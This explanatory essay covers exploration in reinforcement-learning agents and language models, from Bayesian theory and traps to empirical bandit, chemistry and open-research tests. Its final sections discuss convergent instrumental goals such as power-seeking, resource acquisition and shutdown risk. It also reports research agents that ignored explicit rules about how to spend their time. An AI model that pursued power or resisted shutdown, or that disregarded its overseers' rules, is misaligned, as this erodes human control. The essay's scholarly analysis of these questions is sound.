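Leike and Hutter (2015) argue in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* that a discounting agent explores too little because it has to start exploiting soon, while it still knows little and relies mostly on its prior. It therefore keeps any biases the prior had.

"Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality" (Leike and Hutter, 2015) shows that a "dogmatic prior" can keep an agent following any plan a computer could follow, however poor. The prior gives most of its weight to a world in which the first departure from the plan leads to zero reward forever. As long as the agent follows the plan, this world looks exactly like one without the punishment, so the agent never gets evidence against the punishment. For any small positive number ε, the prior can be set so that the agent expects at most ε/(1+ε) per period from a departure. It then follows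 the plan whenever it expects more than ε per period from doing so. With ε = 0.05, an agent that expects 0.06 per period from its present method will not try anything else, even if another method would earn 1.

The chemist with a pessimistic Beta(1, 9) prior would explore if her horizon were long enough, because a failed trial loses her only one week. A longer horizon does not lead the dogmatic agent to explore, because the loss it expects from exploring would last as long as the possible gain.

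This prior is extreme, and Leike and Hutter call it unnatural. They looked for a principled way to exclude it, for instance by requiring that the computer language used to measure program length be easy to translate into a standard one. But the choice of standard language would then need its own justification.

Bayes-optimal agents do better when no mistake is permanent. Leike cites Hutter's result for environments with finitely many states, each reachable from every other, where the next state depends only on the current state and action. In these environments, a Bayes-optimal agent becomes strongly asymptotically optimal if its effective horizon keeps growing, because exploring everything takes a smaller and smaller fraction of that horizon. With a fixed discount factor, a dogmatic prior can still trap the agent.

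### How the discount function limits what an agent can learn

Lattimore and Hutter asked whether any agent could do better than AIXI. They proved three negative results for deterministic agents in deterministic environments.

No agent that must learn a whole environment is strongly asymptotically optimal if its discount function is computable. To be strongly asymptotically optimal, the agent must eventually stop doing long stretches of exploration, and it then misses the reward in some environment where only a long stretch would reach it.

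No computable agent is even weakly asymptotically optimal. For any such agent, there is a computable environment that predicts its next action and gives a reward of 1 for any other action. Lattimore and Hutter point out that this environment is about as complicated as the agent itself, so the result matters mainly if the agent faces a capable opponent.

The third result is that weak asymptotic optimality is impossible for an agent that gives period k a discount weight of 1/(k(k+1)). This agent's horizon grows with age. The periods from t onwards have a total weight of 1/t, and half of that lies from period 2t onwards, so an agent of age 10 cares mostly about the next few dozen periods and an agent of age 1,000 about the next few thousand. An environment may give a high reward only after t consecutive periods of an inferior action, starting at period t. If the agent keeps testing for such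 rewards, each test takes up half of the periods so far, and the average gap between its value and the optimal value never vanishes. If it stops testing, it misses the reward in some environment. Much the same growth in patience gives low regret in bandits, where one play of an arm is always informative.

With geometric discounting, a weakly asymptotically optimal agent exists, but no computer can run it. It acts as though the true environment were the first one on a fixed list to fit its history. In period t it also starts, with probability 1/t, a burst of random actions that lasts log t periods. These bursts take up only about 100 of the first million periods, but their length grows without limit, so they eventually become longer than any fixed horizon.

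The guarantee applies only in the limit, which can take extremely long to approach. Suppose the agent has two actions and must take one particular sequence of 20 actions to win a prize. A burst of random actions produces that sequence about once in a million attempts. The number of bursts grows as ln t, so a million of them would take about e^1,000,000 periods.

### Forcing the agent to explore

In his 2013 doctoral thesis, Lattimore added exploration to AIXI and called the result BayesExp. Before each decision, BayesExp calculates the most it could expect to learn over the next effective horizon. It measures learning by the Kullback–Leibler divergence between its current and updated probabilities for the different environments. If this expected gain is above a threshold, it follows the most informative plan for the whole horizon. Otherwise it takes one step of the plan with the highest expected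 reward. The threshold falls towards zero, so the agent never permanently ignores something it could still learn. BayesExp is weakly asymptotically optimal in all computable environments, including stochastic ones, if its horizon grows more slowly than time.

In the example with the unknown switch, BayesExp would keep trying the second action forever, at ever longer intervals. After a failure in week 106, another try has at most a 1 in 109 chance of success. At γ = 0.9, the agent gives up 0.5 on that try for a gain that it expects to be only 0.046, less than a tenth as much. Leike and Hutter object that BayesExp must also take actions that it knows are very likely to cause extreme losses or be extremely dangerous.

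Thompson's rule also works in general environments. The agent draws an environment at random from its posterior, acts for one effective horizon as if that environment were the true one, and draws again. Leike proved that the expected gap between this agent's value and the optimal value shrinks to zero.

Lattimore and Hutter's proof that strong optimality is impossible covers only agents that do not randomise. A fixed rule certainly loses value in any period when it explores, while a random rule can explore infinitely often even as its probability of exploring shrinks to zero. Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2019) used this in *A Strongly Asymptotically Optimal Agent in General Environments* to build an agent called Inq, for "inquisitive". Inq considers informative expeditions of every length, and the more it expects to learn from one, the more likely it is to take a step along it. Because its prior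 contains finite uncertainty, Inq has only a finite amount to learn, and its probability of exploring goes to zero. If its horizon is bounded, as under geometric discounting, Inq is strongly asymptotically optimal in all computable environments.

Inq explores according to what it could learn, because an agent whose exploration depends only on time can miss rare opportunities. Suppose an action pays off only if the agent takes it in period 2, 4, 8, 16 or a later power of two. An agent that explores with probability 1/t in period t will, on average, explore in only one of these periods, and it has a 29% chance of exploring in none of them.

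| Agent | When it explores | Guarantee in computable environments |
|---|---|---|
| AIXI | if it expects the result to pay | none |
| Lattimore and Hutter's agent | in random bursts of growing length | weak, for environments without chance and geometric discounting |
| BayesExp | whenever it could learn more than a threshold | weak, if its horizon grows more slowly than time |
| Thompson's rule | when it draws an environment that recommends something new | the expected gap shrinks to zero |
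| Inq | at random, more often when there is more to learn | strong, if its horizon is bounded |

Inq can also be very slow. Its chance of taking the next step of a particular m-step expedition is at most 1/(m²(m+1)), and it decides again at each step whether to continue. For a ten-step expedition, that is at most 1/1,100 per step, so the chance of deliberately completing it is below one in 10^30.

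### Traps

A trap is a state from which an agent can no longer reach good outcomes. Asymptotic optimality ignores the loss from entering one, because it compares the agent with the best plan available from its current situation, and inside a trap that plan does no better than the agent. Lattimore and Hutter noted in 2011 that an agent could therefore count as asymptotically optimal by entering an inescapable "hell".

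Leike proved that if an environment always allows recovery from mistakes, and the discount function meets some minor conditions, an asymptotically optimal agent also has regret that grows more slowly than time. This may not hold in environments with traps, where some mistakes are permanent.

Cohen and colleagues (2020) prove that if an asymptotically optimal agent lives in a world that offers repeated chances of destruction, then with probability 1 it is eventually either destroyed or "incapacitated", meaning that it can no longer destroy itself.

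1. A strongly asymptotically optimal agent tries everything. Take any computable plan of any finite length, and any recognisable situation that recurs forever. Suppose the agent carries out the plan in that situation only nine times. Another computable world fits all its experience but gives maximal reward forever after the tenth time. In that world the agent would fall short forever, which contradicts its guarantee. So it must carry out the plan infinitely often.
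2. Suppose some plan, carried out in such a situation, destroys the agent with a probability of at least 1%. The agent's chance of surviving n attempts is at most 0.99^n, which is 37% for 100 attempts and 0.004% for 1,000. It goes to zero as the attempts continue.

The first step relies on what Cohen and colleagues call the No Heaven Assumption, that the agent is not already earning close to the maximum reward forever. If it were, no imagined world could offer it more. The assumption is mild because the agent may still receive the maximum reward infinitely often. For Thompson's rule, BayesExp and Inq, the conclusion holds without it. For weakly optimal agents the result is slightly weaker, in that destruction either happens or stops being possible in any situation that takes up a steady share of the agent's time.

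One of the three researchers wondered as a child whether he could fly if he jumped from high enough. He thought it unlikely, but it bothered him that he could never find out and might be missing a great deal. An agent with a guarantee for every computable world has to find out whether such a jump would let it fly.

The theorem is mathematically general, but three things limit what it implies about real agents.

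First, the proof doesn't establish when the agent will be destroyed, and an agent that explores rarely may survive for a very long time. If it carries out the dangerous plan with probability 1/t in period t, it does so about 21 times in a billion periods and has about an 81% chance of surviving them all.

Second, "incapacitated" covers some harmless cases. If engineers install a guard that blocks every fatal action, the agent is incapacitated under the theorem's definition, though it may still do its work well. An agent also counts as incapacitated if the danger fades. If the nth attempt is fatal with a probability of 1%/n², the total risk over all attempts is below 1.7%, but destruction counts as having become inaccessible because no fixed minimum chance of it remains. Cohen and colleagues reply that for an advanced agent in the real world, being unable to destroy itself would normally mean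 a great loss of ability. Their example is psychiatric hospitals, where even a pen gives patients the means to destroy themselves.

The third limit is that the theorem applies only to agents that must eventually do well in every computable world, including worlds where the tenth leap from a cliff is rewarded forever. An agent that rules out such worlds in advance, or that gives them little weight and maximises expected payoff, can decline to jump. For this reason, Cohen and colleagues consider it reasonable for AIXI to stop exploring. But a Bayes-optimal agent is not necessarily safe, because it will take a fatal action if its prior wrongly makes that action look promising.

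### Leaving exploration to a mentor

Cohen and colleagues propose a more modest guarantee. Their agent, Mentee, exploits by maximising expected reward under its own beliefs. It explores by handing control to a mentor, who may be a person, and does so more often when it expects to learn more. They assume that Mentee's horizon is bounded and that its prior includes both the true environment and the mentor's actual policy. Under these assumptions, they prove that the probability of handing over control goes to zero and that Mentee's value eventually at least matches the mentor's. Mentee can outperform the mentor because it also plans for itself.

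Mentee was tested on a ten-by-ten grid containing reward dispensers and traps. Each cell had a 20% chance of being a trap, which gave a reward of −30 forever. The mentor knew where the traps were and otherwise moved at random. Over 20 runs, Mentee earned more on average than Inq, BayesExp, Thompson's rule and the mentor itself, and it handed control to the mentor in about 7% of steps. The comparison favours Mentee because only Mentee had access to the mentor.

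The method's safety depends partly on the choice of mentor. A surgeon may be a safe guide to surgery but not to flying. Even a good mentor makes only the exploration safe, and Mentee can still enter a trap while exploiting if its beliefs are wrong. In earlier work on environments with finitely many states, Kosoy avoided this by letting the agent take an action in a given state only if it had seen the mentor take it there. That agent's total regret stays finite if the mentor always has some chance of choosing the best action. The rule fails in environments where states never repeat.

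## How current AI systems explore

Developers train a language model to predict text, then train it further on tasks and human feedback, without building in a prior, a discount factor or a rule for exploring. Researchers can find out how it explores only by giving it choices and recording what it picks. Some tests are two-armed bandits, for which the theory gives a right answer, and others are closer to real research, where nobody knows the right answer.

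### Bandit problems in a prompt

The simplest test is to describe the arms in words, list the results so far and ask the model for its next choice. In *Can large language models explore in-context?*, Krishnamurthy and colleagues (2024) gave such problems to the models of the time, which could learn only from the prompt. Most configurations failed, typically because after some round the model never chose the best arm again. The researchers call this a suffix failure, and it has the same effect as incomplete learning.

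*DORA Explorer* (Gurjar, Ishmam and Marino, 2026) reports that only one of the 32 prompt designs led to reliable exploration. That design used GPT-4 with a prompt that hinted at exploring, gave each arm's average instead of the raw results, and asked the model to reason step by step.

Gurjar and colleagues tested a small open model, Llama-3.1 8B, over 500 rounds. They varied its temperature, which controls how randomly it picks each word, and compared the model with standard rules such as upper confidence bounds.

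| Player | Runs that never chose the best arm in the second half | Average regret |
|---|---|---|
| Upper confidence bounds | 1% | 18 |
| Thompson's rule | 0% | 26 |
| Always the arm with the best record | 47% | 49 |
| Llama, temperature 0 | 90% | 90 |
| Llama, temperature 1 | 85% | 87 |
| Llama, temperature 1.5 | 0% | 35 |

At temperatures up to 1, the model lost nearly twice as much as a greedy rule that always plays the arm with the best record. More randomness helped, but at 1.5 the model could not settle consistently on the best arm and gave more invalid answers. The researchers ran each model setting only 20 times.

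*Rigidity in LLM Bandits with Implications for Human-AI Dyads* (Wang, Ward and Zhang, 2026) tested DeepSeek, GPT-4.1 and Gemini-2.5 on a choice between two planets, X and Y, that sometimes yield gold. Each model played 200 games of 100 rounds in every condition. When both planets yielded gold 25% of the time, the models almost always tried X first. At a temperature of 0, they spent at least 80% of the rounds on a single planet in 90% to 97% of games, and they switched after only 3% to 9% of failures. An agent with the same flat prior for both planets switches as soon as its first try fails, at any discount rate, because its estimate for X drops to 1/3 while its estimate for Y stays at 1/2.

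The models lost nothing by staying on one planet in that condition. In the other condition, X paid off 75% of the time and Y 25%, and at low or moderate temperatures each model collected about 73 or 74 payoffs per game. A player who always picked X without looking at the results would average 75. Wang and colleagues did not run the game with Y as the better planet, so the high scores may only reflect the models' habit of starting with X. The models also had to answer with a single character, which left them no room to reason.

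In *Do Multi-Agent LLMs Explore Each Other?* (Choi, Li and colleagues, 2026), a model delegated arithmetic questions to one of two peers for 50 rounds. One peer answered correctly 60% of the time and the other 50%. Before each choice, the prompt showed how often the model had used each peer and how well that peer had done. Qwen2.5-7B, GPT-4 and GPT-5 each played 30 games. All three tended to settle on one peer within the first few rounds, often the worse one, and keep it for nearly the whole game. A program using upper confidence bounds mostly ended up with the better peer.

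The models settled on one peer too early, after a handful of rounds, when the difference between the two records was mostly noise. Ending up with the worse peer doesn't by itself show poor exploration, because 50 rounds are too few to tell 60% from 50% reliably. Even if an agent split the rounds evenly, the worse peer would have the better record about one time in five.

Choi and colleagues also studied larger groups of models that consulted each other on benchmark questions. Prompting the models to balance exploring and exploiting often worked worse than picking peers at random. Results improved when an algorithm based on upper confidence bounds picked the peers. GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, is the newest model in any of these two-armed tests.

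### When information is free

A model may explore too little in a bandit problem because it favors immediate payoff over information, or because it is bad at identifying which choice would be most informative. Tests in which gathering information doesn't reduce payoff can distinguish these causes.

Guiomar, Torre and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning under uncertainty in humans and language models*, used a game with four buttons. One shows red 90% of the time, and the other three show red 50% of the time. A player presses buttons for 2 to 15 rounds, in which some buttons may be unavailable, and is then scored only on whether they name the biased one. The best possible strategy is to always press the available button that is most likely to be the biased one, which leads to the right answer in 67.8% of games.

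The 46 people who completed the experiment were right about 61% of the time, and so was GPT-5 mini, one of the best models. The researchers divided each player's shortfall into the loss from pressing the wrong buttons and the loss from drawing the wrong conclusion. In eight models run with both short and long reasoning, longer reasoning cut the loss from wrong conclusions by 10.9 percentage points on average, but the loss from wrong buttons by only 3.0. Several models drew conclusions at least as well as people, but every model chose its buttons less well. Impatience can't explain this, because pressing an informative button takes no more time than pressing a useless one.

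Larger models explore much better than small ones when exploring is their only task. In *Look Before You Leap*, Ye, Shi and colleagues (2026) put models into three text-based worlds: a household, a science simulation and a crafting game. They gave each model up to 100 steps to gather as much useful information as it could, then counted how many of the places, objects and possible actions on a prepared list it had discovered. A small model, Qwen3-4B, used each explorer's notes when it attempted tasks in the same worlds.

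| Explorer | Share of the list discovered | Change in Qwen3-4B's success rate (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 89.5% | +8.6 |
| GPT-4.1 | 49.3% | +2.0 |
| Llama-3.1 8B | 30.9% | −1.7 |
| Qwen3-4B | 28.5% | −2.2 |
| Qwen3-4B after training on tasks | 18.8% | −0.8 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 22.2% | −0.7 |
| Qwen2.5-7B after training on tasks | 12.6% | −1.2 |

Claude Opus 4.5 used between 62 and 98 of its steps on average, depending on the world, and GPT-4.1 between 25 and 51. Part of the gap between them therefore comes from GPT-4.1 stopping earlier, although further steps carried no penalty. The weakest explorers' notes did more harm than good. *UltraHorizon* (2025) also reports that in long exploration tasks, some models submitted their answers too early and others too late.

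Reasoning models may have an advantage here too. *Large Language Models Think Too Fast To Explore Effectively* (2025) reports that most models of early 2025 did worse than people at Little Alchemy 2, a game about combining elements to discover new ones. The exception was o1, an early reasoning model from OpenAI.

### Choosing chemistry experiments

A chemist can usually run only a few of the experiments she might try. *LLM Sequential Decision Making Under Uncertainty in Biochemical Domains* (Akke, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tests GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Kimi 2.5, Qwen3.5 and GLM-4.7 on this problem, using seven datasets on proteins, reactions, molecules and catalysts. The datasets already contained the results for most candidates, so the researchers could look up the outcome of any experiment a model chose. In one dataset, a model picks 50 of 1,728 reaction conditions in ten batches of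 five, and in another, 100 of 159,129 protein variants.

The models mentioned exploration in their written reasoning 92% of the time, but this reasoning had little connection to their choices. Another language model rated how strongly each piece of reasoning aimed at exploring, and the researchers compared these ratings with three measures of whether the chosen experiments covered new ground. Two of the measures had no correlation with the ratings, and the third had only a weak one.

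The reasoning models picked candidates whose results were easier to predict than those picked by a greedy rule, which ignores uncertainty. A Bayesian agent's exploration premium is never negative, but these models chose as if theirs were negative. They stayed close to the experiments already listed in their prompts, a tendency that Akke and colleagues call context-stickiness. The comparison uses a statistical model to measure uncertainty, and a language model that knows some chemistry might have good reason to be more certain about some candidates. But the tendency did not depend on how much chemistry the prompt contained.

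The researchers tried three remedies:

- Telling the models to explore changed none of the measures.
- A tool that calculated each candidate's expected result and uncertainty closed about half the gap to the statistical methods that take uncertainty into account.
- Removing the list of past results from the prompt, while keeping the tool, brought the models to about the level of Thompson's rule.

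The third remedy made the models explore more but did not reliably improve their results. With ten batches, extra exploration has little time to help. On average over the datasets, no version of the models clearly beat the average statistical method, although the models beat the best statistical method on two datasets.

The models also overreacted to new data. A Bayesian agent's estimate may rise or fall after a trial, but the expected change is always zero. The models' beliefs moved too far to meet this condition, and the first batch of results moved them about three times as much as later batches did. An agent that overreacts to early results will drop good options too soon, even if it is patient.

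### Open research questions

Kirgis, Kapoor, Schwartz and colleagues (2026), in *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, went further and gave agents whole research questions. They took the questions from two unpublished AI papers, so the agents could not have seen the answers. The agents had six days and thousands of dollars in credit for calls to AI models. The researchers who wrote those papers reviewed the agents' two results and rejected both.

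The agents proposed directions that impressed the reviewers, but quickly rejected them because of poor or synthetic data. They gave up their most ambitious aims within the first day and never fundamentally changed their approach after that. Both finished hours before the deadline and had spent less than half of their credit, although the researchers had encouraged them to use it all. They also ignored explicit rules about how much time to spend exploring.

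Dropping an idea after a bad first result can be right, as it was for the chemist with γ = 0.9. But a test on synthetic data is weak evidence about whether an idea works, so it should hardly have changed the agents' estimates. The agents also gave up on the first day of six, when abandoning a good idea loses the most. Leaving credit unspent was even harder to defend. The credit was worth nothing to them after the deadline, so any further experiment with some chance of improving the paper was worth running.

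The evidence is detailed but narrow. Kirgis and colleagues spent over a hundred hours reading the agents' logs, but they studied only two papers, and the reviewers knew that an AI had written the submissions and may have preferred their own approach. The researchers also note that they are known for a particular position in the debate on self-improving AI. A different program around the same model might manage its time and budget better. The co-authors disagree about the cause. Some think the agents lack creativity, while others think they became locked into their early conclusions.

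### An island without a task

In *Is this machine playing?*, Cloos, Norelli and colleagues (2026) gave no task to 13 agents running on Claude Opus 4.7 and placed them on separate copies of a simulated island with hills, twelve cubes, a rock and a ring. Each agent stayed for 30 hours. Every hour, the program reset the island and cleared the agent's working context, but the agent kept its notes.

The agents climbed, built towers, laid out pictures and ran experiments. Almost all found that throwing the rock hard enough creates extra cubes, an effect the designers had built in for them to discover. Six agents found that a block flies much higher if the agent throws it in mid-jump, which the designers did not know.

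The researchers then gave these agents four goals, with an hour for each, and compared them with 13 agents that had never been on the island. The experienced agents put an average of 10.3 objects on the highest peak, compared with 3.5 for the newcomers. Eight of the 13 experienced agents built more than two five-block towers, compared with two newcomers. The groups did about equally well on the tallest single tower, and two experienced agents built lower towers than any newcomer did.

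False notes explain at least some of these failures. One agent had written that it could not stack blocks reliably by placing them and should throw them instead. Its towers became significantly taller when the researchers deleted the note. Another never recorded how to jump onto a platform, and it never stood on one in 30 hours or in the tests that followed. Like a player who abandons a good arm, these agents gave up on a method that works, and nothing they did afterwards corrected the mistake.

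The prompting limits what the experiment shows about an agent's own inclination to explore. A file in each agent's workspace described it as curious, easily bored and interested in exploring and learning. Whenever an agent stopped, the program prompted it to continue, so it never had to decide whether further exploring was worthwhile. The researchers ran five more agents without the file and with a shorter system prompt, to see how much the behaviour depended on the prompting. The tests of skill, though, only compared agents that had the file. Those tests show that a model can learn useful things over 30 hours if its instructions encourage curiosity, but not that it would choose to do so on its own.

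Cloos and colleagues call the behaviour play. According to UNN's *AI agents were left alone without any tasks*, the cognitive scientist Eunice Yiu thinks the agents may be playing but that the paper does not establish it. The lack of rewards on the island matters more to the question of exploration, because it meant the agents gave up nothing by exploring.

### Does exploration rise with the number of choices left?

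According to the theory, an agent should explore more when it has more choices left. Without discounting, an arm with a flat prior is worth trying instead of one with a known payoff of up to 0.50 when one choice is left, and up to 0.65 when six are left.

Psychologists test this on people with the horizon task, which Wilson and colleagues introduced in 2014. As *Random Exploration is Random* (2026) explains, participants play a series of games with two slot machines. The experimenter dictates the first four plays, either two on each machine or three on one and one on the other. The participant then has either one free choice or six. What they learn from the first free choice is useful only in the six-choice games, where it can improve later choices. Researchers compare the first free choice in the two conditions, because up to that point the games differ only in how many choices remain.

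The task also distinguishes two kinds of exploration, defined in *CogBench* (2024). Directed exploration is choosing the machine that has been played only once. Random exploration is choosing the machine with the lower average when both have been played twice. People use both. According to *Exploring the Sensitivity of LLMs' Decision-Making Capabilities* (2023), they mostly exploit when they have one choice to make, but when they have six, they start by exploring and gradually shift to exploiting.

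Results for language models are old and inconsistent. *Using cognitive psychology to understand GPT-3* (Binz and Schulz, 2022) gave GPT-3 a written version of the task and found no sign of directed exploration. *Exploring the Sensitivity of LLMs' Decision-Making Capabilities* repeated the test on three OpenAI models and reported a human-like balance between exploring and exploiting after simple changes to the prompt. *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind* (2025) used the task to evaluate Llama models and Centaur, a model meant to stand in for human participants. Part of that evaluation measured how well the models predicted people's choices, which is a different skill from exploring.

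There appears to be no published horizon-task result for any leading model of 2025 or 2026, so it is unknown whether current models explore more when they have more choices left.

Guiomar and colleagues varied the length of their button game. With extended reasoning, models were right an estimated 40 percentage points more often, on average, after 15 rounds than after two. Models that had to answer with a single token improved by only about three points. This shows that reasoning helps models use additional evidence, but not that they would give up more payoff to get it, because they don't have to give up any in this game.

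A simple way to test whether a model takes the horizon into account is to tell it that one option pays off 60% of the time, that another has an unknown success rate drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, and how likely the game is to end after each round. If that chance is 10%, the untried option's index is 0.70 and the model should try it. If the chance is 50%, the index is below 0.59 and the model should not. A model that makes the same choice in both cases is ignoring the horizon.

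### Why models explore poorly

Impatience is the first explanation to consider under the theory. A language model has no explicit discount factor, and it may weigh later payoffs differently from one prompt to the next. But impatience can at most reduce the value of exploring to zero, which would make a model behave like a greedy rule. Llama-3.1 8B did worse than the greedy rule at ordinary temperatures, and the models in the chemistry tests avoided uncertain candidates more than a greedy rule did. Impatience also can't explain poor sampling when information is free. An unstable time preference may add to the problem, but none of these experiments measured a model's discount factor.

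There is more direct evidence that training can reduce exploration. In tests by Ye and colleagues, training only on completing tasks reduced the share of the world that Qwen3-4B discovered from 28.5% to 18.8%. Alternating this training with rounds that rewarded discovery raised the model's success rate on tasks from 73.9% to 77.2%, and to 79.5% if it could explore first. Such training may have the same effect on larger models, but the experiment covered only models with four and seven billion parameters. Claude Opus 4.5 discovered nearly 90% of the listed items, so a commercial model can explore well when prompted to.

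The prompt also affects exploration, though its wording seems to matter less than the data in it. A hint to explore was part of the one design that worked for Krishnamurthy and colleagues, but direct instructions to explore did little or nothing for newer models in the chemistry and peer-selection tests. Summarising the results helped GPT-4 in 2024, but GPT-5 settled early on one peer even with a summary in its prompt. Removing past results entirely had the clearest effect, which suggests that models imitate the choices in their prompts.

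Poor estimates of uncertainty are the explanation that fits the widest range of results. An agent can't direct its exploration towards the options it knows least about if it doesn't know which ones they are. This would explain why the chemistry models wrote about exploring and then chose familiar candidates, and why a tool that calculates uncertainty helped them. It would also explain why longer reasoning in the button game improved the models' conclusions more than their sampling. One open model in that game, gpt-oss-20b, wrote about 8,000 to 12,000 tokens per sampling round and 2,000 to 5,000 for its final answer, so too little reasoning doesn't explain its poor sampling.

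If this explanation is right, another program can help by calculating uncertainty outside the language model. The algorithm that improved the choice of peers, the tool in the chemistry tests, and the index-based methods for choosing which model to test next all do this. But when past results stayed in the prompt, the chemistry models with the tool still explored less than they would have by following its rules.

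## When a goal-directed AI would invest in research

Some writers on AI risk argue that a capable agent would want better knowledge and technology almost whatever its goals were. Omohundro (2008) held in *The Basic AI Drives* that any goal-seeking system would tend to model its own operation and improve itself unless its designers explicitly counteracted these tendencies. The philosopher Nick Bostrom generalised the argument in 2012. He defined a convergent instrumental goal as one whose attainment would raise an agent's chances of success for a wide range of final goals and situations, and he inferred that many intelligent agents would probably pursue such goals. Standard examples are survival, resources, knowledge, greater intelligence and better technology. Cheaper energy, for instance, could help both an agent that makes paperclips and an agent that protects whales.

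Bostrom cautioned that even an agent with such instrumental reasons may be hard to predict, because it may think of ways to act on them that nobody else has considered. Knowledge can also stop being useful. His example is the sea squirt, whose larva swims until it finds a suitable rock, attaches itself for good and then digests part of its own brain. Even a superintelligent agent with no rivals might decide against developing a technology, for example because it would never need it or because it discounts the future so steeply that the investment is not worthwhile. A few goals directly oppose knowledge and power. LessWrong Wiki's *Basic AI drives* mentions an AI whose goal is to use as few resources as possible, or to be as unintelligent as possible.

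### Information that costs nothing

The argument for research is strongest when information is free. Suppose an agent must choose once between a method that certainly yields 0.6 and a method that is equally likely to yield 1 or 0. Without more information, it should take the 0.6. Now give it a free test of the uncertain method that is right 80% of the time. After a good result, the uncertain method has an expected value of 0.8, so the agent uses it. After a bad result, the agent takes the 0.6. The two results are equally likely, so the agent now expects 0.7. If the test were right only 55% of the time, neither result would change the agent's choice, so the test would be worth nothing.

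A free test can't have negative value for an agent that maximises expected payoff. The agent can ignore the result and do what it would have done anyway, so its best choice after each result is at least as good as its original one. This is known as Good's theorem, after the statistician I. J. Good. Bostrom pointed out that models of this kind assume that the agent doesn't value knowledge for its own sake and that other agents can't see what it knows. For example, a seller who discovers a fault in her goods may be worse off than one who never checked, if buyers can tell that she knows.

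Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default*, uses the same reasoning to show that free information is a convergent instrumental goal. He represents ignorance about an agent's goals by assigning random values to a finite set of outcomes. The method favours no outcome and rules out only the case where the agent cares about nothing. An agent's power is the range of probabilities it can give to the outcomes. Free information never narrows this range, because the agent can ignore it. An agent with random values is therefore at least as likely to accept free information as to refuse it.

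If the information strictly widens the range of possibilities, a random agent is more likely to accept it than to refuse. It may still refuse, because the new possibilities may be irrelevant to its goal. Every agent with any preferences gains only if the range widens in every direction. In that case, each would also give up something or run a small risk to get the information.

Tarsney acknowledges that information is almost never free. If research takes ten periods, the agent gives up whatever it could have achieved by starting immediately. Neither plan then offers everything the other does, so the result about free information no longer applies. He also proves that no complete ranking by power can predict what a random agent would choose in every case.

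His proof compares two positions, which can be read as two research projects that bear on ten possible outcomes. The first project would let the agent rule out any one outcome, leaving the other nine equally likely. The second would let it triple the weight of any one outcome, giving that outcome a probability of 25%. An agent satisfied with nine of the ten outcomes prefers the first project, which guarantees success, while the second gives it a 92% chance. An agent satisfied with only one outcome prefers the second, which gives it a 25% chance of success instead of 11%. Which project a random agent is more likely to choose therefore depends on how easily agents are satisfied, and we can't work that out just from being ignorant of their goals.

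### What the time is worth

When choices repeat, the value of information depends on how often the agent will use it. Suppose the 80% test takes one period, in which the agent earns nothing. An agent that weights its N remaining periods equally earns 0.6N without the test and expects 0.7(N−1) with it, so the test is worth running only if N is above 7.

The same comparison works for a longer project. An agent's present method yields 1 per period. Research takes L periods, during which the agent produces nothing, and with probability p it finds a method that yields h per period. The agent breaks even when

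(N−L) × (ph + 1 − p) = N,

which gives

h = 1 + L/((N−L)p).

This is the counterpart of the delay formula for discounting agents, with a fixed number of periods in place of γ. For a ten-period project with a 10% chance of success to be worth running, the new method must be at least 11 times as good as the old one if the agent has 20 periods, 2.11 times as good if it has 100, and 1.10 times as good if it has 1,000. Agents with these three horizons could therefore disagree about whether to run the project even if they had the same beliefs and the same reward per unit of output.

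The value of research also depends on whether the goal is to produce as much as possible before an end date or a fixed amount as soon as possible. If the fixed amount would take N periods with the old method and N/h with the new one, research shortens the time on average only if pN(1 − 1/h) is greater than L.

| Periods N | Factor needed, as much as possible by a deadline | Factor needed, fixed job as soon as possible |
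|---|---|---|
| 20 | 11 | none is enough |
| 100 | 2.11 | none is enough |
| 200 | 1.53 | 2.00 |
| 1,000 | 1.10 | 1.11 |
| 10,000 | 1.01 | 1.01 |

A faster method can't save more time than the job would have taken. If ten periods of research have a one-in-ten chance of finding a way to finish a 100-period job instantly, they save ten periods on average, which only makes up for the time the research takes. An agent with a modest, well-defined task may therefore have no reason to look for a better method, however good it might be.

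A goal with a long horizon justifies repeated attempts at research. If success would double the yield and the agent can start another project whenever one fails, it should keep trying as long as it has more than 110 periods left. An agent with 1,000 periods would spend about 100 of them on research on average and produce about 1,800 units instead of 1,000. An agent with 100 periods would not start a project.

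### Goals that need only one success

Some goals only have to be achieved once. In *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) cite an example from the computer scientist Marvin Minsky, in which an agent tasked with proving the Riemann hypothesis, a mathematical conjecture, turns the planet into computing equipment. If such an agent doesn't discount, has no deadline and faces no danger, it cares only about the probability that it eventually succeeds, and it loses nothing by spending time on research. It should carry out any project that could raise that probability, even by a tiny amount after a thousand years of work.

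A small risk of shutdown changes this. Suppose an agent's present method would achieve the goal with probability V if it used the method now. A ten-period project has a 10% chance of making success certain and otherwise changes nothing. If the agent faces a probability d of being shut down in each period, and the goal is lost if that happens, the project is worthwhile when

(1−d)^10 × (V + 0.1 × (1−V)) > V.

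| Chance of success now | Chance after the project, without shutdown risk | Highest shutdown risk per period at which the project is worthwhile |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10.9% | 21% |
| 50% | 55% | 0.95% |
| 90% | 91% | 0.11% |
| 99% | 99.1% | 0.01% |

An agent that would almost certainly fail if it acted now has little to lose by waiting, so it should do research even when its risk of shutdown is high. An agent that is already 99% sure of success should do research first only if that risk is below about one in 10,000 per period.

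The first column gives the chance of achieving the goal, which can be high even if the method is poor. For example, an agent might be able to try again in every period, with a 1% chance of success each time and a 1% risk of shutdown after each failure. It will eventually succeed with a probability of about 50%, so by the table it should skip the project, even though the project might replace its method with a perfect one.

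Goals that give a payoff in every period can also be nearly met. If an agent already gets 95% of the highest possible payoff, no discovery can raise that payoff by more than a factor of 1.053, and the ten-period project is worthwhile only with more than 1,910 periods left. At 99%, it needs more than 9,910. But being close to the goal isn't always enough to stop research. An agent that maximises the probability of success and loses nothing by delay will keep working on the last 1% forever. An agent will stop at 99% only if delay makes it worse off or its goal counts 99% as enough.

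### Shutdown and replacement

A constant risk of shutdown acts like a discount factor, so an agent with a 10% risk per period and no other reason to discount would need the ten-period project to improve its method by a factor of 19.7. If the agent is instead replaced by a successor with the same goal, the new method still serves that goal, and the relevant risk is that the work is lost.

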